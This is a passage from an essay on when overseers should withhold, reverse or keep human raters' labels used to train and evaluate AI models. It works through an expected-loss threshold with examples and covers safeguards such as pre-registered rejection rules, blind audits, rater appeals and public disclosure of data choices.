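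Overseers may also look harder for faults in labels they dislike. In a 1992 experiment by Peter Ditto and David Lopez, people tested their saliva with a paper strip for a supposed enzyme deficiency. The strip couldn't change colour. When the researchers said an unchanged strip meant bad news, people waited longer to accept the result and were more likely to repeat the test. Rechecking is sensible, but rechecking only the bad results leaves people with too many good ones. A developer is in a similar position when doctors mark its model's answers dangerous. Benchmark audits that check only a model's failures have the same flaw.

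Overruling can also remove a legitimate view. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the less consistent annotators, they also filtered out people who tended to rate requests as less harmful. If some of those people simply had a more permissive view, the remaining labels would make that view look rarer than it is. A profession's view can disappear in the same way. An overseer who withholds every label that sounds too blunt may leave a model with no labels from doctors who believe patients deserve a plain answer.

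### When withholding costs less than using the label

These risks have to be weighed against the harm from using bad labels. Let p be the chance that a label is wrong, L the loss from using a wrong label, and d the loss from dropping a label, which includes the money spent on it and whatever the model or benchmark loses without it. Using the label has an expected loss of p × L, and withholding it costs d. The overseer should withhold it when:

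pL > d

If L is ten times d, the overseer should withhold any label with more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

Take 1,000 agreed labels, of which 5% are wrong. Without further evidence, each has an expected loss of 0.05 × 10d, or half of d, so the overseer should use them all. Now suppose that a test flags 70% of the wrong labels and 4% of the right ones:

| | Labels | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
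| **Wrong** | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| **Right** | 950 | 38 | 912 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 73 | 927 |

Flagged labels are wrong in 35 cases out of 73 (48%), compared with less than 2% for unflagged labels. The next table gives the total loss, in multiples of d, for each way of treating the flagged labels when there are only two possible labels, such as "safe" and "unsafe". The overseer uses all the unflagged labels in every case, so the 15 wrong ones among them add 150 to each total.

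| Flagged labels | Loss from flagged labels | Loss from missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Use** | 35 × 10 = 350 | 150 | 500 |
| **Withhold** | 73 × 1 = 73 | 150 | 223 |
| **Reverse** | 38 × 10 = 380 | 150 | 530 |

Withholding the flagged labels cuts the loss by more than half. Reversing them is worse than having no test, because it corrects 35 labels but makes 38 correct ones wrong.

Reversal has its own threshold. If q is the chance that the replacement label is right, the expected loss from reversing is (1 − q)L, which is less than d only if q is above 1 − d/L. If L is ten times d, the overseer must be more than 90% sure of the new label. When there are more than two possible labels, showing that the old one is wrong does not by itself justify that confidence, because several replacements remain.

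A second test can provide the missing evidence. If it has the same success rates as the first and its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's, it will flag about 24.5 of the 35 wrong labels and 1.5 of the 38 right ones. A label that both tests flag is then wrong 94% of the time, so the overseer could reverse it if there are only two options. Two tests that rely on the same clue would not justify a reversal. Alternatively, the overseer can pay somebody to settle each flagged label for certain, which is worthwhile whenever it costs less than d.

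The overseer has to estimate these numbers. It can plant errors to measure how many wrong labels a test flags, and use items with known answers to measure how many right ones it flags. The share of wrong labels is harder to estimate, because a shared bias can hide most of them, but the decision to withhold isn't very sensitive to it. With this test and an L of ten times d, the overseer should withhold flagged labels as long as at least 0.6% of all labels are wrong.

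A test can flag labels without any knowledge of the subject. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs*, use patterns in models' answers to find benchmark questions that may be faulty, such as those that weak models get "right" more often than strong ones. They then send these questions to experts for review, which is appropriate because a flag can't show what the correct answer is.

L can also depend on the direction of a mistake. If marking a dangerous dose "safe" would do 50 times as much harm as losing a label, the overseer should withhold a "safe" label when its chance of being wrong is above 2%. Marking a harmless answer "dangerous" may do only twice as much harm as losing a label, which raises the threshold to 50%. But d can be large too. The harm from South Africa's delay in treating HIV came from setting aside correct advice, and people may also die if a medical chatbot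 never learns when to send them to hospital.

### Training and evaluation

In training, one careless mistake among thousands of good labels probably does little harm, and a label on a common kind of question is easy to replace. L and d are then both small, and only their ratio matters. A shared error is more harmful because it appears repeatedly in the reward model's training data. The model will learn a rule from a hundred labels that all approve water for babies, but it may learn nothing in particular from a hundred unrelated mistakes.

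For that reason, the overseer should apply the rule to groups of similar labels as well as single ones. Dropping more labels also does more harm. If the overseer drops ten of 200 labels on infant feeding, the model can still learn from the rest, but dropping all 200 would leave it with no labels on the topic. If the fault affects the whole group, the overseer should plan to collect new labels.

Withholding disputed labels has an advantage in evaluation that it lacks in training, because the overseer can report how much those labels could change the result. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions with disputed answers to 30, and a model gets 300 of the other 470 right. Its full score must be between 300 and 330, or 60–66%, whatever the correct answers to the disputed questions are. If another model's range is 70–76%, the overseer can rank the two without settling the dispute.

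Sometimes a decision depends on the disputed labels. A developer might plan to release a model only if it gives dangerous advice on fewer than 5% of the questions, and find that the rate could be anywhere from 4% to 7%, depending on how the disputed labels are resolved. A wrong label could then lead the developer to release an unsafe model or hold back a safe one, so it makes sense to pay for a much more expensive check than any single training label would justify.

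### Facts and values

The rule assumes that a label can be wrong, as a label about a dose or a diagnosis clearly can be. For a preference between two tones of voice, p can only be the chance that the label misrepresents what the rater values or what the overseer asked the rater to judge.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest handling an unreliable rating according to its cause. If the rater had no opinion, as with the erratic scores for a greeting, the overseer should exclude the response or give it less weight. If the rater formed a preference only when asked, the response is weak evidence and the developer should improve how it asks. If the rating comes from a fault in the task, the developer should fix the task or screen the raters. One person scored a reply that merely repeated the user's words at 47 and later at 1, which the researchers attributed to careless reading.

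The researchers recommend keeping genuine preferences, even unsettled ones. They put only one of their 44 cases of conflicting scores in this group. An annotator had scored a chatbot response 63 and then 85 for agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person. The researchers took this as a real view that was not fully formed. One person's interpretation of two scores is weak evidence, but it would be odd to discard a political opinion because the annotator was still thinking it through.

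An overseer is not entitled to reverse a value judgment as if it were a mistake. If a developer wants its chatbot to wait before giving a poor prognosis, but three cancer doctors want it to state the prognosis plainly, the developer can adopt its own policy. It should then record the label as company policy and keep the doctors' verdict beside it, so that anyone reading the data can see who made the choice, and patients or doctors who object know whom to argue with.

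Many labels combine a factual belief with a value judgment. A rater who labels an answer "too alarming" may believe that alarmed patients avoid treatment, and may also have a view about how much distress it is acceptable for a doctor to cause. The overseer can use evidence to question the factual belief without questioning the value judgment.

### What each defect justifies

If two factual labels contradict each other, at least one is wrong, so using both causes a loss of at least L, while withholding both causes a loss of 2d. If L is ten times d, the overseer should withhold both until somebody resolves the conflict. The same applies to nine labels that can't all be right, since using them all causes a loss of at least 10d and withholding them causes a loss of 9d. Neither calculation shows which label is wrong, so the overseer can't reverse any of them on this evidence. Where there may be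 no correct order, as with responses that differ only in style, a cycle in the raters' preferences doesn't justify withholding labels on the ground of error.

When a rater's verdict doesn't fit their reasons, the overseer should usually ask the rater first, because losing a label is much worse than sending a short message. If the doctor who wrote "could kill a newborn" replies that they clicked "safe" by mistake, the overseer can reverse the label. This is the easiest reversal to defend, since the new verdict comes from the doctor. Otherwise, a failed reason raises p only a little if the rater's skill is well established, and much more if it isn't or if the label certifies the reasoning itself.

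**Shared bias.** Evidence of a shared bias usually concerns a group of labels, so it can show that some are wrong without showing which. Suppose a panel approves 18 out of 60 planted dangerous answers, or 30%. The chance that a given "safe" label is wrong also depends on how many of the answers being labeled are dangerous. If 200 of 1,000 answers are dangerous, the panel will approve about 60 of them. If it also approves all 800 harmless ones, 60 of its 860 approvals are wrong, or 7%. That error rate is too low to justify withholding when L is 10 times d, but high enough when L is 50 times d. If half the answers are dangerous, 23% of the approvals are wrong, which is high enough to justify withholding in both cases.

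To reverse a label because the raters share a bias, an overseer needs evidence about that particular item. Arithmetic can show that raters misread a test result, and a biopsy can show that they misjudged a mole, but patients' average pain scores can't show that they misjudged any one knee.

### Safeguards against convenient rejections

An overseer can use any of these arguments as an excuse, because every panel has some weakness and a developer that dislikes its raters' verdict can always find one afterwards. The overseer should therefore write down the grounds for withholding labels before seeing them, without mentioning which verdict a label supports. For example, it is fair to withhold any label whose written reason supports the opposite verdict, but not to withhold labels that "seem overcautious", because that lets the overseer reject whatever is inconvenient.

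Platforms that supply raters already publish such rules, though mainly to decide who gets paid. Prolific's *Who should I reject* lets researchers reject the work of participants who skipped crucial questions, failed attention checks or made little effort. In studies of five minutes or longer, researchers can reject a participant for failed checks only if the participant failed more than one. The University of Pittsburgh advises its researchers to explain in advance when they will reject work, because a rejection can harm a participant's rating and Prolific bans participants who collect many. Neither lists giving an unpopular opinion as a ground for rejection.

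Overseers should decide whether to pay a rater separately from whether to use the rater's label. An overseer may have good reason not to use a label even when the doctor who gave it did everything right, for example because the question was faulty, and should still pay the doctor. Raters who know this have less reason to guess what the client wants.

Li and colleagues apply stricter rules to their own tests of safety benchmarks. They put each result through six checks and a fixed sequence of decisions, and the first problem in the sequence determines its status. They then either permit reliance on the result or give a reason for withholding permission. Of ten combinations of model and benchmark, three were ineligible, three used an unvalidated scoring method, two failed a numerical check and two counted as exploratory. None could have counted as confirmed, because the team had not yet implemented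 two of the checks.

The team also disclosed that it had dropped a planned human audit of the results. It then withdrew the claims that depended on the audit and renamed its main measure, as the plan required in that case. Any long project will depart from its plan somewhere, but if the team records each change, outsiders can judge whether it was convenient.

Blind audits help control the remaining bias. The overseer should review labels the developer likes as well as those it dislikes, and remove anything that reveals which model wrote the answer or how the label affects that model's score. Reviewers will often need to see the verdict to compare it with the reasons, but they can ask themselves whether they would make the same objection if the raters had reached the opposite verdict on the same evidence. In a 1984 experiment by Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston, a similar instruction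 reduced people's bias in judging studies of the death penalty, whereas telling people to be fair and unbiased did not.

Raters should also have a right of reply, because they may know of an exception the overseer has missed, such as a condition that makes the usual dose dangerous. The overseer should state the objection without suggesting a preferred answer, since a strong hint may sway even experts. If the reply depends on medical claims the overseer can't assess, an outside doctor can judge the original item before seeing either side's view.

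Prolific's appeals procedure offers a model because someone other than the person who rejected the work makes the final decision. According to Prolific's *Why was my submission rejected*, a participant who believes a researcher wrongly rejected their work for being too fast can message the researcher, and can go to the company if they hear nothing within seven days. If Prolific finds the rejection unfair, it removes it from the participant's record and may pay them. A developer could similarly give the final decision to a doctor who has no stake in the model's score.

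The last safeguard is a public record of the choices that shaped the labels, such as whether to remove a single item or all of a rater's work, and where to set the threshold. Harvey and colleagues found that published studies leave out many of these choices.

Some benchmark teams now disclose more about their reviews. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that its review of FrontierMath had flagged errors, but it withheld revised scores until people had checked the flags. The announcement also states that OpenAI supports the project, so readers can take that interest into account. A month later, Epoch AI released the corrected version, reported how many problems it had changed or removed, and kept the old version available for comparison. *HLE-Verified* likewise lists the questions that remained unsettled.

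These records concern reference answers, which outsiders can often check by working through the problem. When an overseer overrules doctors, the record should also show how many labels the overseer withheld or reversed, on what grounds and in which direction. If a developer withheld 60 "dangerous" labels on its model's answers and only five "safe" ones, readers would know to ask why.
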